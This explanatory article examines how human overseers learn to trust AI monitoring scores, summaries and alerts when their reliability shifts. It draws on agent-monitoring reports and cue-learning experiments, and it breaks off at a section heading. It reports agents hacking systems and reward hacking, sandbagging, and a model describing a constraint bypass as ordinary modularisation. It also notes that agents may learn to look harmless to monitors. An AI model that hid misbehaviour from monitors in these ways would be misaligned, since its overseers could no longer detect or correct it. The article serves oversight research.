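# How Human Overseers Learn to Trust AI Monitoring Signals Whose Reliability Changes

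## What signals do overseers of AI agents rely on, and why does their reliability change?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by running commands, editing files, opening web pages or sending messages, and using the results to choose its next step. A single task may run for hours and produce more text than its user could read in a day. An agent's overseers are the people responsible for it. Some are engineers who assign an agent a task and check on it occasionally. Others work on security teams and oversee thousands of sessions that colleagues or customers started. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the record of a 2025 seminar in Germany, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define human oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while they run, to reduce risk sufficiently. One condition they name for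 effective oversight is "epistemic access", meaning that the overseer can find out what matters about the situation.

Agents produce so much text that overseers seldom get this access by reading it themselves. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the Hugging Face incident of 2026, a hack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Hall and Thompson (2026) recount in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens (word fragments) long. METR's small team handed much of the reading to other AI models, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and warned that these models might have made mistakes nobody caught.

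Everyday oversight works in much the same way on a smaller scale. A monitor, a program that is often itself an AI model, reads the agent's actions or reasoning and produces a monitoring signal, which the overseer reads. Psychologists would call this signal a cue, a piece of information that predicts an outcome imperfectly. For decades they have run experiments on how people learn a cue's validity (how well it predicts) and how much weight people come to give it. Most of those experiments used laboratory tasks, so whether their findings apply to overseeing agents has to be argued case by case. But it is already clear that a monitoring signal's validity can change from one week to the next with nothing on the overseer's screen to show it.

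### Scores, summaries and alerts

According to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a language model called GPT-5.4 Thinking was monitoring the company's internal coding agents in March 2026, and people reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, reports that monitoring now covers all internal use of Astra with tools, including training runs and tests, and that the system pages people who can stop the work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reports that monitoring also covers all tool-using work for outside customers.

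The monitor reads nearly everything in a session: the inputs, the agent's chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts), its tool calls and what the tools returned. By late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers in front of the human responders. The lowest is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that work on a model's internal activity instead of its text. Above it are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The overseer therefore sees a signal produced by several programs, and a change in any one of them can change it.

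Overseers may receive a score, a summary or an alert. OpenAI's monitor, for example, assigns each flagged piece of work a category of misbehaviour and a severity score from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, used a finer scale to re-grade sessions of its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes this scale, on which 0 is a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is damage on the order of deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company.

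A summary is a short prose account that conveys more than a number but can also go wrong in ways a number cannot. OpenAI has AI models diagnose failures across millions of conversations, explaining what went wrong and quoting the evidence. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it used to read transcripts, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. Such a summary might describe every event accurately but still present a break-in as sensible problem-solving.

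An alert is a signal meant to get someone's attention, usually triggered when a score crosses a threshold. In OpenAI's system, the highest-priority alerts page the security team, while lower-priority alerts are sent less urgently. A version OpenAI described in July 2026 could pause a session and alert its user, who could let the work continue after finding that the alert was a false alarm.

The number of alerts depends heavily on the severity threshold. OpenAI had Astra redo the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks in a simulated workspace, and the monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) at severity 3 or higher. It flagged about 7,400 (13.62%) at severity 1 or 2, and none at severity 4. OpenAI reports that severity 4 alerts have so far occurred only by mistake or in synthetic tests of the monitor, so an overseer judging only from real work would conclude that the system's most serious alert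 is always wrong.

### What an alert is worth

Two numbers describe a monitor that sorts sessions into flagged and unflagged. The hit rate is the share of truly bad sessions that it flags; the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. The base rate, the share of all sessions that are bad, is a property of the traffic rather than the monitor. An overseer with a queue of alerts mostly wants to know the precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and this depends on all three rates.

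Suppose a monitor with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% checks 10,000 sessions, of which 1% are bad. It flags 90 of the 100 bad sessions and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The overseer therefore receives 288 alerts, of which 31% are correct (the monitor's precision). If the base rate of bad sessions then falls to 0.1%, perhaps because the developer has trained the agent better, the monitor flags nine of the ten bad sessions and about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision drops to about 4%, even though the monitor itself has not changed.

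In symbols, with base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*:

precision = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The same relation is easier to see in odds. The odds that an alert is correct equal the odds that any session is bad multiplied by *h*/*f*, which is 45 for this monitor. An alert therefore raises the odds from 1:99 to 45:99 at the higher base rate, and from 1:999 to 45:999 at the lower one. The starting odds fell about tenfold because the traffic changed, and 96% of alerts are now false. An overseer who sees this may well decide that the monitor has broken, even though *h*/*f*, which is a property of the monitor, has not changed.

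The absence of a flag is also a signal. At the 1% base rate, the monitor leaves 9,712 sessions unflagged, and ten of those, about one in a thousand, are bad. Overseers accept that risk whenever they leave an unflagged session unread, though few will have seen the figure.

Developers and researchers estimate hit rates on cases where they already know the right answer. In one of Anthropic's tests, a classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Paid testers who saw the same commands caught 13.6%. Hall and Thompson ran several AI models over transcripts that human reviewers had labelled. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on the way a task awards its score) and around 80% of sandbagging (hiding one's true abilities). In the running example, that false-alarm rate and an 80% hit rate would produce 495 false alerts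 and 80 correct ones, a precision of 14%. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but do not look feasible where someone must catch nearly every case.

The base rate of serious misbehaviour in ordinary work is probably far below 1%. OpenAI's simulation gives some idea of how low a monitor's false-alarm rate then needs to be. Even if all 34 flags had been wrong, the false-alarm rate at severity 3 would have been only about 0.063% in that sample, some thirty times lower than in the running example. To learn the precision, the share of flags that were correct, someone has to review the 34 cases and decide which were real.

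### Why the numbers move

A validity shift is a sudden or gradual change in a cue's validity. It can come from a change in the base rate, the hit rate or the false-alarm rate. The table below shows some cases for 10,000 sessions; the rates in its last two rows are assumed for illustration.

| Situation | Bad sessions | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | Bad sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
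| Starting point | 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% | 10 |
| Base rate falls to 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% | 1 |
| Threshold rises (hit rate 80%, false-alarm rate 0.5%) | 100 | 80 | 50 | 62% | 20 |
| New agent model is harder to read (hit rate 60%) | 100 | 60 | 198 | 23% | 40 |

A monitor's reliability can change when its developer updates it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous, instead of asking the user for approval. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened it, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

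The update clearly improved the classifier, but unevenly. On the unseen attacks, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. A user who had learned from experience that the classifier stops a certain kind of attack could therefore be wrong about that kind after an update that improved the classifier overall. Anthropic also warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were malicious by design. The company gives no false-alarm rates with the two figures, so they do not show how precision changed.

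Other version changes can make a signal hard to interpret or stop it entirely. OpenAI has raised the number of misbehaviour categories it tracks from 6 to 11, and a rise or fall in flags across that change would be hard to interpret. When Hall and Thompson tried two newer Claude models as auditors, both refused to label the logs under the prompt that had worked for the other auditors. An organisation that switched to one of these models without checking could have lost its signal.

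**A moved threshold.** The same monitor produces different alerts when someone changes the score that triggers them. In the third row of the table, alerts are correct twice as often as before, an improvement the overseer would notice. The number of misses has also doubled, but the overseer would not be able to tell this from the alert queue.

**Different tasks.** If a monitor catches nearly all reward hacking but four-fifths of sandbagging, its overall hit rate depends on how often each occurs, which in turn depends on what people ask their agents to do. For this reason, OpenAI treats its simulation results from employees' coding work as a poor direct measure of safety among outside customers. Some tasks also leave a monitor with less evidence. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, evaluated Astra, the user programming interface did not consistently supply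 summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. If the same gaps occurred in practice, a monitor that relies on those summaries would have the least evidence in some of the sessions that most need monitoring.

**A new agent model** can change how reliable a signal is. The best-documented case is the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. OpenAI asked a monitor questions about what each model had done and checked its answers against the known truth. The monitor generally did worse on Astra than on Sol when it could read the chain of thought, with or without the actions, but it did better when it saw only the actions. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought that often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs. Wording also contributed. On coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, Astra tended to describe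 its workaround as ordinary modularisation, while Sol wrote more openly about bypassing the constraint.

False alarms also depend on the agent. In the same coding tasks, some of Sol's harmless sessions contained temporary hacks that looked suspicious to the monitor but that Sol later undid. Hit rates and false-alarm rates therefore apply to a particular pairing of monitor and agent, and figures from one pairing are at best a rough guide to another.

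In the simulation of 54,218 tasks, Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or higher (0.135%) and Astra received 34. This difference could mean that Astra misbehaves about half as often, a fall in the base rate, or that the monitor catches less of its misbehaviour, because the monitor judged the tasks by their chains of thought and Astra's reveal less. If Astra behaved no better than Sol but the hit rate halved, the count would be much the same. Other tests suggest that Astra does behave better. In simulated workplaces, where OpenAI counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised transactions, Astra's rate was 3.4% and Sol's was 18.8%. Most of the fall in flags therefore probably reflects a lower base rate, though we can't tell from the count exactly how much.

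An agent may also learn to look harmless to its monitor, and this lowers the hit rate while the overseer's screen grows quieter.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

An overseer's response to these shifts depends on both beliefs and actions, which may not match. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It treats reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it, but workload, lack of time, effort and confidence in one's own judgment often prevent people from acting on that intention. An overseer may trust a monitor's alerts but leave them unopened because the queue is too long, or distrust a summary but act on it because reading the full transcript would take an afternoon.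 Experiments that ask people to rate their trust may therefore give different results from experiments that record what people do, even for the same signal.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can actually do. For a monitoring signal, it is the match between a person's trust or reliance and the signal's reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also define resolution, which is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability changes trust only slightly. Functional specificity, their other measure, is how far trust attaches to particular functions instead of the whole system. An overseer might, for example, trust a monitor to catch reward hacking but doubt that it catches sandbagging.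 The reliability of a monitor's alerts (its precision) and the reliability of its silence (which depends largely on the hit rate) can also move in opposite directions, as they do when someone raises the alert threshold, so a person can be well calibrated about the alerts and still badly overtrust the silence.

People have trusted older automation both too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

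In the running example, under-reliance means the overseer stops opening alerts because two out of three are false. The overseer then misses the 90 bad sessions among the 288 alerts, and would have to read about 9,000 randomly chosen sessions to find as many. Over-reliance means treating every unflagged session as safe. At the starting hit rate, the overseer misses ten bad sessions this way. If a new agent model lowers the hit rate to 60%, the overseer misses forty, but the number of alerts falls only from 288 to 258, a drop that ordinary weekly variation could hide.

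## How do people learn what a fallible cue is worth?

To notice that a signal has become worse, an overseer needs some idea of how good it was. Most experiments on how people form such ideas use multiple-cue probability learning, a method from the 1950s. A person predicts an outcome from several fallible cues, finds out what happened, and repeats this over many trials. In *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies*, Holzworth (1999) found 315 publications on this kind of learning.

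### One trial at a time

In 1965 Todd and Hammond gave 72 students cards and asked them to estimate the number on the back of each from three cues: the size of a circle, the position of a line across it and the position of a pointer on its rim. Some students then learned the true number, which psychologists call outcome feedback. In most experiments with numerical estimates, the experimenter calculates the true number by giving each cue a fixed weight, adding up the results and including some random variation, so even a person who knew the weights would often be slightly wrong. Participants have to work out the weights from the trials.

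Little and Lewandowsky (2012), in *Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, distinguish tasks with continuous ("metric") cues from those with discrete ("nonmetric") cues, which are often yes-or-no. The best-known nonmetric task is the weather prediction task, which Knowlton, Squire and Gluck (1994) used with memory-impaired patients in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*. On each trial, participants see one, two or three of four cards, predict sun or rain, and are then told the correct answer. Two of the cards predict the weather fairly well and two only weakly.

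In *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?*, Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex (2022) replaced the cards with cartoon sea animals that preferred sun or snow, and tested 22 adults over 100 trials. Sun and snow each came up 50 times. The animal that most strongly favoured snow appeared alone nine times, and snow followed on eight of them. A participant who answered "snow" all nine times would be told once that they were wrong, even though "snow" was the best prediction available. The researchers counted "snow" as the correct answer.

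An overseer's task has a similar form. For each session, the overseer sees the monitor's severity score, its summary and whether it raised an alert, then judges the session. In the numerical form they would estimate how much harm the agent did, and in the yes-or-no form they would only say whether the session was harmful. An investigation then establishes the truth. After enough sessions, a researcher can calculate each signal's validity from how closely it tracked the investigators' findings. The researcher can also calculate how much weight the overseer gave each signal from how closely their judgments followed it, without asking them what they were thinking.

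### The lens model

Egon Brunswik, the psychologist whose theory inspired these experiments, pictured cues as a lens between a person and something the person can't observe directly. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, give the example of a tourist in Manhattan who guesses the heights of skyscrapers from the number of floors and the buildings nearby. After each guess, a guide tells the tourist the true height. The tourist's accuracy depends on how well the cues predict height and how well the tourist uses them.

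The lens model equation separates these influences. Researchers fit two regressions to the same trials, one predicting the outcome from the cues and the other predicting the person's judgment from the same cues. The equation then breaks down the correlation between judgment and outcome:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The table defines each symbol. The subscript *e* marks the environment, and *s* marks the person judging. The table also gives values from an experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers (1965), which Holzworth summarises, and from *Determinants of linear judgment*, a meta-analysis of 259 judgment tasks by Karelaia and Hogarth (2007).

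| Symbol | What it measures | Peterson, Hammond and Summers | Average of 259 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_a (achievement) | Correlation between the person's judgments and the true outcomes | .73 | .55 |
| R_e (predictability) | Correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts them | .83 | .79 |
| R_s (consistency) | Correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum of cues that best reproduces them | .90 | .80 |
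| G (matching) | Correlation between those two weighted sums | .94 | .81 |
| C (unmodelled agreement) | Correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained | about .10 | .05 |

There are two terms because each regression splits its target into a part that the cues predict and a leftover part. The leftovers do not correlate with any weighted sum of the cues, so judgments can correlate with outcomes only if the predicted parts correlate with each other or the leftovers do. An overseer's C would be positive if they had noticed something useful that the researcher left out, such as the time of night a session ran, or if they combined the signals in a useful way that no weighted sum can express.

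In the 1965 experiment, 57 people each made 200 predictions from three cues. Perfect use of the cues would have given an achievement of .83, and they reached about .73. Their responses correlated about .85 with the optimal responses. That correlation equals G times R_s, because the inconsistent part of a person's responses is unrelated to the optimal weighted sum. Dividing it by the consistency, R_s, of .90 gives a G of about .94, and multiplying it by the predictability of .83 gives a first term of about .71. The remaining .02 may reflect a small C, or rounding and averaging across people.

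If people had applied their own weights with perfect consistency, the first term would have been about .78. If they had used the best weights but remained as inconsistent as they were, it would have been about .75. Inconsistency therefore reduced their accuracy slightly more than wrong weights did. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that inconsistency reduced accuracy across their 259 tasks. A formula that consistently applied each person's own weights would have achieved .64 on average, compared with the .55 that people achieved themselves.

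One possible cause of the inconsistency is that people look for patterns in random sequences. Peterson and Ulehla tested this in 1965 by having 21 people throw a die to generate the events themselves, which left no sensible reason to expect a pattern. These people chose the most likely outcome more often than 21 others who saw prearranged sequences. An overseer who treats two sessions differently despite identical scores, summaries and alerts may be making a similar mistake, unless they have noticed a real difference between the sessions.

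### What people learn while validities stay fixed

People learn which cues are better. In 1962 Summers had ninth-grade students make judgments from three visual cues of different validity, and the students relied on each cue in proportion to its validity. The 57 people in the later experiment also ranked their cues correctly, and their weights were clearly separate after the first 40 trials. But their weights averaged about .41, .33 and .21, while the best values were .50, .33 and .17, so they relied too little on the best cue and too much on the worst.

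This flattening probably reduced their accuracy very little. If the three cues varied equally and independently, predictions from a formula using the average person's weights would correlate about .99 with those from the optimal formula. The typical G was about .94, so individuals' weights probably differed from the best ones more than the average suggests, in ways that partly cancelled out. Smedslund, who ran the first experiments of this kind in 1955, had already reported slow learning and large differences between people.

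Weighting signals about equally hurts judgment more when one signal should get most of the weight. Karelaia and Hogarth found that matching averaged .91 in tasks where all cues should get equal weight, but .80 in tasks where each cue should get more weight than all the weaker ones combined. By the same logic, an overseer who relies about equally on a monitor's score and its summary will do well if both are about equally good, but much less well if the summary is nearly worthless.

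More cues also make matching harder. Matching averaged .88 with two or three cues and .71 with more than three. Practice raised achievement by .18, or 44% of its starting level, over an average of 103 learning trials. Random noise in the outcomes did not seem to stop people from finding good weights, since across the 259 tasks neither matching nor consistency was related to how predictable the outcome was.

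*Information integration in multiple cue judgment* (Juslin, Karlsson and Olsson, 2008) cites considerable evidence that people can combine cues only by adding up what each one contributes. This works well in most laboratory tasks, where the experimenter produced the outcome by adding up the cues. It works less well for an overseer whose signals affect each other's worth. For example, a low score from a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning is reassuring when the reasoning is available, but gives little reassurance when most of it is missing, as it was in some of the UK AI Security Institute's long cyber tasks. No single weight for the score is right in both situations. In a 1965 experiment by Hammond and Summers, 30 people learned to make better use of a cue with a curved relation to the outcome, but this is easier to learn than how one cue's worth depends on another.

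People may not always add up their cues, either. In the sea-animal task, Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues analysed the 20 adults who had performed above chance. These adults chose the likelier outcome 88% of the time when two animals agreed and 83% of the time when a single strong animal appeared alone. When the two strong animals pointed to opposite outcomes, a third, weaker animal should have decided the choice, but people did no better than chance (54%). Each person saw only eight such trials, so the evidence is weak. Still, an overseer who sees a high score and a reassuring summary might also underuse a third, weaker signal that could break the tie.

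**Cues that point the unexpected way** seem harder to learn. In *Global Cue Inconsistency Diminishes Learning of Cue Validity*, Wang, Christie and colleagues (2016) asked 107 students to referee a game between two computer players. Each player spread tokens over three boxes, and whoever had more tokens in at least two boxes won. On each of 400 trials, a student could open one box before naming the winner. Only one box was informative, and it predicted the winner on 75%, 85%, 95% or 100% of trials, depending on the student's group. The player with more tokens in that box usually won in the "consistent" groups, while the player with fewer usually won in the "inconsistent" groups. The box was equally valid either way, and its validity never changed.

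Students whose box was right 95% or 100% of the time soon learned to open it, while those whose box was right 75% or 85% of the time barely learned to prefer it. Students in the inconsistent groups opened the informative box less often, but the evidence for this difference is weak. The Bayes factor for including the effect was 1.22, where 1 would mean that the data support including it and leaving it out equally.

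Once students had opened the informative box, they mostly read it correctly. Even the inconsistent group with 75% validity followed the right rule 78% of the time. Their main difficulty was finding out which box to open. This may be why noise hurt these students so much but made no difference to matching across the 259 tasks, since most experiments show people all the cues at once. An overseer with time to open only the summary or only part of the transcript is more like Wang and colleagues' students.

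Other experiments support the idea that a cue's expected direction matters. In 1965 Björkman found that twelve-year-olds learned a rising relation between two lengths better than a falling one. Scholten and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which 258 people completed 246 trials of a task like weather prediction, with faces as cues. Most of the data came from a version in which people judged whether a witness was telling the truth. Participants answered faster and more accurately when trustworthy-looking faces went with truth than when they went with lies. A calm, well-written summary may have a similar effect to a trustworthy face. If a monitor wrote its most reassuring summaries about sessions in which the agent had argued its case well, overseers might be slow to learn to distrust them.

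### Do people know what they have learned?

Psychologists have argued for three decades, largely on the basis of the weather prediction task, about whether people learn cue weights consciously. If they do, an organisation could ask its overseers how much they rely on each signal, but if they learn without awareness, their answers could be wrong even when they are trying to be honest.

The original evidence for unconscious learning came from patients with amnesia, who have difficulty remembering past events. Knowlton and colleagues found that these patients learned at the same rate as healthy people, going from 50% to about 65% correct. This suggested that people learn the probabilities gradually, by a process like the one behind habits and skills. Kalra (2025), in *Asking the right questions*, reviews further evidence for this view, including a study in which a distracting second task reduced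 what people could report about the cues but not their accuracy. But the evidence from patients is harder to interpret than it first appeared. Kalra notes that patients with amnesia do worse than others in the first 50 trials, while Kemény (2014), in *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization*, describes them as keeping up at first and falling behind later.

Studies that ask healthy people directly tend to find good insight. In three experiments, *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (2006) found that participants had accurate knowledge of both the cues and their own use of them. *Learning in a changing environment* reports good insight in three more experiments, in which the cues' validities changed during the task. Kemény asked children after every prediction whether they had guessed, followed intuition, thought they knew the answer, remembered it or used a rule. Predictions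 that the children attributed to guessing or intuition were no better than chance, both early and late in the task. If the children had been learning unconsciously, some of these predictions should have been better than chance. But only 15 children who did the real task gave enough answers of each kind for this analysis, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

A third position is that implicit and explicit processes both contribute. Across eight experiments, *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Multiple Cue Judgement* (Rolison, 2009) found clear evidence that people need deliberate thought to learn negative cues, for which a high value predicts a low outcome, but not to learn positive ones. Rolison also notes that experts such as physicians often have poor insight into how they reach their judgments. This position fits the evidence better than either extreme. Overseers' reports about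 their own reliance are therefore worth collecting, but they need to be checked against what the overseers do. A signal whose high values mean "safe" may also take more deliberate effort to learn than one whose high values mean "dangerous".

### Where the comparison with oversight is weak

Laboratory cues are usually simple shapes or numbers that the experimenter supplies. A severity score is similar, but a summary is prose, so the overseer first has to judge how worrying it is. This extra step does not necessarily make learning worse. Among tasks with more than three cues, Karelaia and Hogarth found higher achievement when people had to work out the cue values themselves (.62) than when experimenters supplied them (.46). People who worked out the values matched the environment better but were less consistent, and they also seemed to use information that the researchers had not measured.

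Monitoring signals also overlap more than most laboratory cues. A score, a summary and an alert may all come from the same model reading the same transcript, in which case seeing all three agree gives an overseer little more information than seeing one. In the meta-analysis, cues did not overlap at all in 62% of the laboratory studies, but they overlapped in every field study. Across the 259 tasks, people matched the environment less well when cues overlapped, but they also gained more from practice in those tasks. It is therefore hard to say whether having less overlap makes laboratory results too optimistic or too pessimistic.

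Delayed feedback is probably a bigger problem. In the weather prediction task, the answer appears within seconds, while an overseer may wait days for an investigation, and many sessions are never investigated. According to Kalra, habit-like learning depends on immediate feedback, and experimenters delay feedback when they want to block this kind of learning. If people in the laboratory learn partly in this way, overseers would have to rely on deliberate reasoning and memory instead.

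The largest difference is how common bad cases are. In the sea-animal task, each outcome came up 50 times in 100 trials. If 1% of sessions are bad, an overseer who reads 100 random sessions will see one bad session on average, and has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none. Reading only flagged sessions would show them bad cases much sooner, but none of the ones the monitor missed.

Rarity also lowers a signal's validity as the lens model measures it. With base rate *b*, hit rate *h*, false-alarm rate *f* and *q* for the share of all sessions that the monitor flags, the correlation between alert and harm is:

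validity = (*h* − *f*)·√(*b*(1 − *b*)) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

For the earlier example monitor, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, this gives .88 if half of all sessions are bad, as they might be in a laboratory version of the task. It gives .52 if 1% of sessions are bad and .19 if 0.1% are. The same monitor would therefore be harder to learn about in practice, where bad sessions are rarer, than in an experiment.

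A correlation also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although missing a serious incident is usually far worse than opening a false alert. An overseer who deliberately overestimates the danger of doubtful sessions might do the job better than a colleague with a higher achievement score.

Finally, the lens model equation uses one set of weights for a whole run of trials. Scholten and colleagues object that it therefore cannot show when a person changed how they used a cue. This matters little while validities stay fixed, but if a researcher fitted the equation across a change in the monitor, an overseer who had correctly adjusted their weights could look inconsistent. When Peterson, Hammond and Summers reversed the order of the cue weights halfway through an experiment with 29 nurses, they had to track the nurses' weights in blocks of 20 trials to see the nurses adapt.

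## How fast do people relearn when a cue's validity shifts?

*Multiple Probability-Learning with Shifting Weights of Cues* (Peterson, Hammond and Summers, 1965) describes an early test of how people respond when the validity of fallible cues changes. Twenty-nine nurses predicted a number from three cues over 200 trials and were told the true number after each prediction. For the first 100 trials, the best weights for the cues were 2/3, 1/3 and 0. From trial 101, the first and third cues swapped weights.

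According to Holzworth's summary, the nurses weighted the cues in the right order within the first 20 trials and kept doing so until the change. Afterwards they did not get the order right until the third block of 20 trials (trials 41 to 60 after the change), so it took them at least twice as long the second time. The old weights were nearly useless during this period, since their predictions would correlate only .20 with those from the new weights if the cues varied equally and independently.

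Hoffmann, von Helversen and Rieskamp (2019), in *Testing learning mechanisms of rule-based judgment*, cite this experiment and two later ones as evidence that people adjust to a change more slowly than they learned the original task. This may be because they learn less from each trial after a change, or because they learn just as much from each trial but start further from the correct judgments.

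### Old weights have to be undone

The greater distance the weights had to move after the change is enough to explain what the nurses did. Suppose a learner starts with all three weights at zero and, after every trial, moves each weight 2% of the way towards its best current value. After 20 trials the weights are .22, .11 and 0, which are much too small but already in the right order. By trial 100 they are .58, .29 and 0. If the best values then reverse, the weights 20 trials later are .39, .30 and .22, still in the old order. The order flips only about 31 trials after the change. Averaged over blocks of 20 trials, the weights would be almost equal in the second block after the change and correctly ordered in the third.

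This reproduces the nurses' result with a learner whose speed never changes. Someone starting from nothing ranks the cues correctly almost at once, because any learning pushes the best cue ahead, but someone who starts with the wrong ranking has to get halfway to the correct values before the ranking changes. An overseer who has used a monitor for months already has a ranking, and may go on ranking its signals wrongly for some time after their reliability shifts, even while learning at a normal rate.

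Old weights also do not seem to fade with time. In 1973 Brehmer and Lindberg trained 144 students on a single cue and tested them immediately, a day later or a week later. They found no forgetting over the week, whether the cue's validity was .43 or .89. An overseer who takes a week's leave while a developer replaces the monitor will probably still use the old weights on returning.

In another experiment, the same two researchers had people learn one task, then a second in which the cue was more or less valid. People did better on the original task after working with a more valid cue and worse after working with a less valid one. If this carries over to AI monitoring, a temporary fault in a monitor could leave overseers using it less well even after the developer has repaired it.

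Hoffmann and colleagues measured relearning in a way that does not depend on getting an order right. Fifty-one people judged how many small animals, from 0 to 50, each of a series of comic figures had caught. The figures varied in their ears, nose, hair and shirt stripes. After every judgment, participants saw the correct answer and the points they had earned. For the first 200 trials, the four features had weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. For the next 200, the weights of the two best features fell to zero, and those of the other two rose to 4 and 6. Participants knew from the instructions that the best way to judge the figures might change, but not when.

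People's average error fell from 9.1 in the first 25 trials to 6.2 just before the change, then jumped to 10.6 and fell to 7.4 by the end. The final errors in the two tasks are not directly comparable, because the correct answers were more spread out in the second. If the feature values were evenly distributed, a person who ignored the figures and always answered 25 would have had an average error of about 9.4 in the first task and 12.3 in the second. People's error was about a third lower than this by the end of the first task and about 40% lower by the end of the second, so on average there is little sign here that relearning was slower.

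People varied widely around the average. Some became accurate soon after the change, while others did not improve in 200 trials. The standard deviation of people's errors rose from 2.0 at the end of the first task to 3.6 at the end of the second. A model in which learning slows with every trial described about a quarter of the participants better than the other formal learning models the researchers compared. A team of overseers could adapt well on average and still include several people who keep reading a signal as they did before it changed.

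In a 1973 study of 180 students, Dudycha, Dumoff and Dudycha varied the number of trials before the shift and found no systematic effect on how well students learned the new task. This is mildly reassuring about long-serving overseers, because it suggests that experience itself doesn't slow relearning, but nobody in these experiments had spent more than a few hundred trials with a cue.

### Sudden and gradual changes

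A new agent model can change a signal's validity overnight, while a slow change in the tasks people give their agents may change it over months. Speekenbrink and Shanks studied both kinds of change in *Learning in a changing environment* (2010). They tracked how people's use of cues developed during the task in three experiments, and found that people responded to both abrupt and gradual changes, with no evidence that they adapted to the two in qualitatively different ways. Hoffmann and colleagues list this paper as the exception to the older finding that relearning is slow.

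Rolling regression, a method Hoffmann and colleagues describe, can track changes in the weight a person gives each cue. The researcher estimates the weights from trials 1 to 50, then from trials 2 to 51, and so on to the end. A shorter window would reveal a change sooner but give noisier estimates. An organisation could apply the same method to an overseer's recorded judgments. But if the overseer judged ten sessions a day, a window of 50 would span a working week, and the estimates would mix old and new habits for several days after a change.

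Speekenbrink and Shanks also asked whether people's learning is global or local. In global learning, people learn a general relation between cues and outcome, as the lens model assumes, and apply it to every case. In local learning, they remember earlier cases and predict whatever happened in the most similar ones. In the first two experiments, both a global model, the Bayesian Linear Filter, which Speekenbrink and Shanks had devised, and a local model, the Associative Learning Model, fitted the data. They designed the third experiment to separate the two kinds of learning, and its results gave more support to global learning.

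Suppose a monitor changes and an overseer finds that its high severity scores on database work have become unreliable. A global learner would give the score less weight everywhere, including on web tasks where they have not yet seen it fail. A local learner would keep trusting it there until they had collected new examples. Global learning is faster when the change affects all tasks, but it misleads when the change is uneven, as it was when Anthropic updated its classifier.

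The participants' good insight into what they had learned suggests that people can report changes in how they weight cues. A 1972 study by van Bolhuis-Bouma and Oostlander found less insight. The researchers had 23 students combine three directions into one, with some directions counting for more than others. After 140 trials, they either reversed the weights of the most and least important directions or stopped giving feedback. However well the students performed, they described what they were doing only in very general terms. Directions may be hard to put into words, and the newer experiments examined insight into changing cues more directly, so they are better evidence here.

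People who notice that a cue's validity has shifted do not necessarily change what they say and what they do together. In 1972, Bauer trained 192 students to predict events or to estimate their probabilities, and then shifted the probabilities. The shift affected predictions and estimates differently, and the estimates were sensitive to it. An overseer who correctly reports that a monitor has become less reliable may still act on its alerts much as before.

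Even stated estimates may not follow a gradual change smoothly. Some researchers have found that people track a changing probability accurately but revise their estimates in occasional steps. *Further perceptions of probability* (Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg, 2024) found that this pattern depends on what people know about the task beforehand and on how they give their answers. The best laboratory performance may therefore come partly from participants knowing what sort of change to expect. An overseer with no reason to think that a monitor's reliability can drift lacks that advantage.

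### Does it matter whether the signal gets better or worse?

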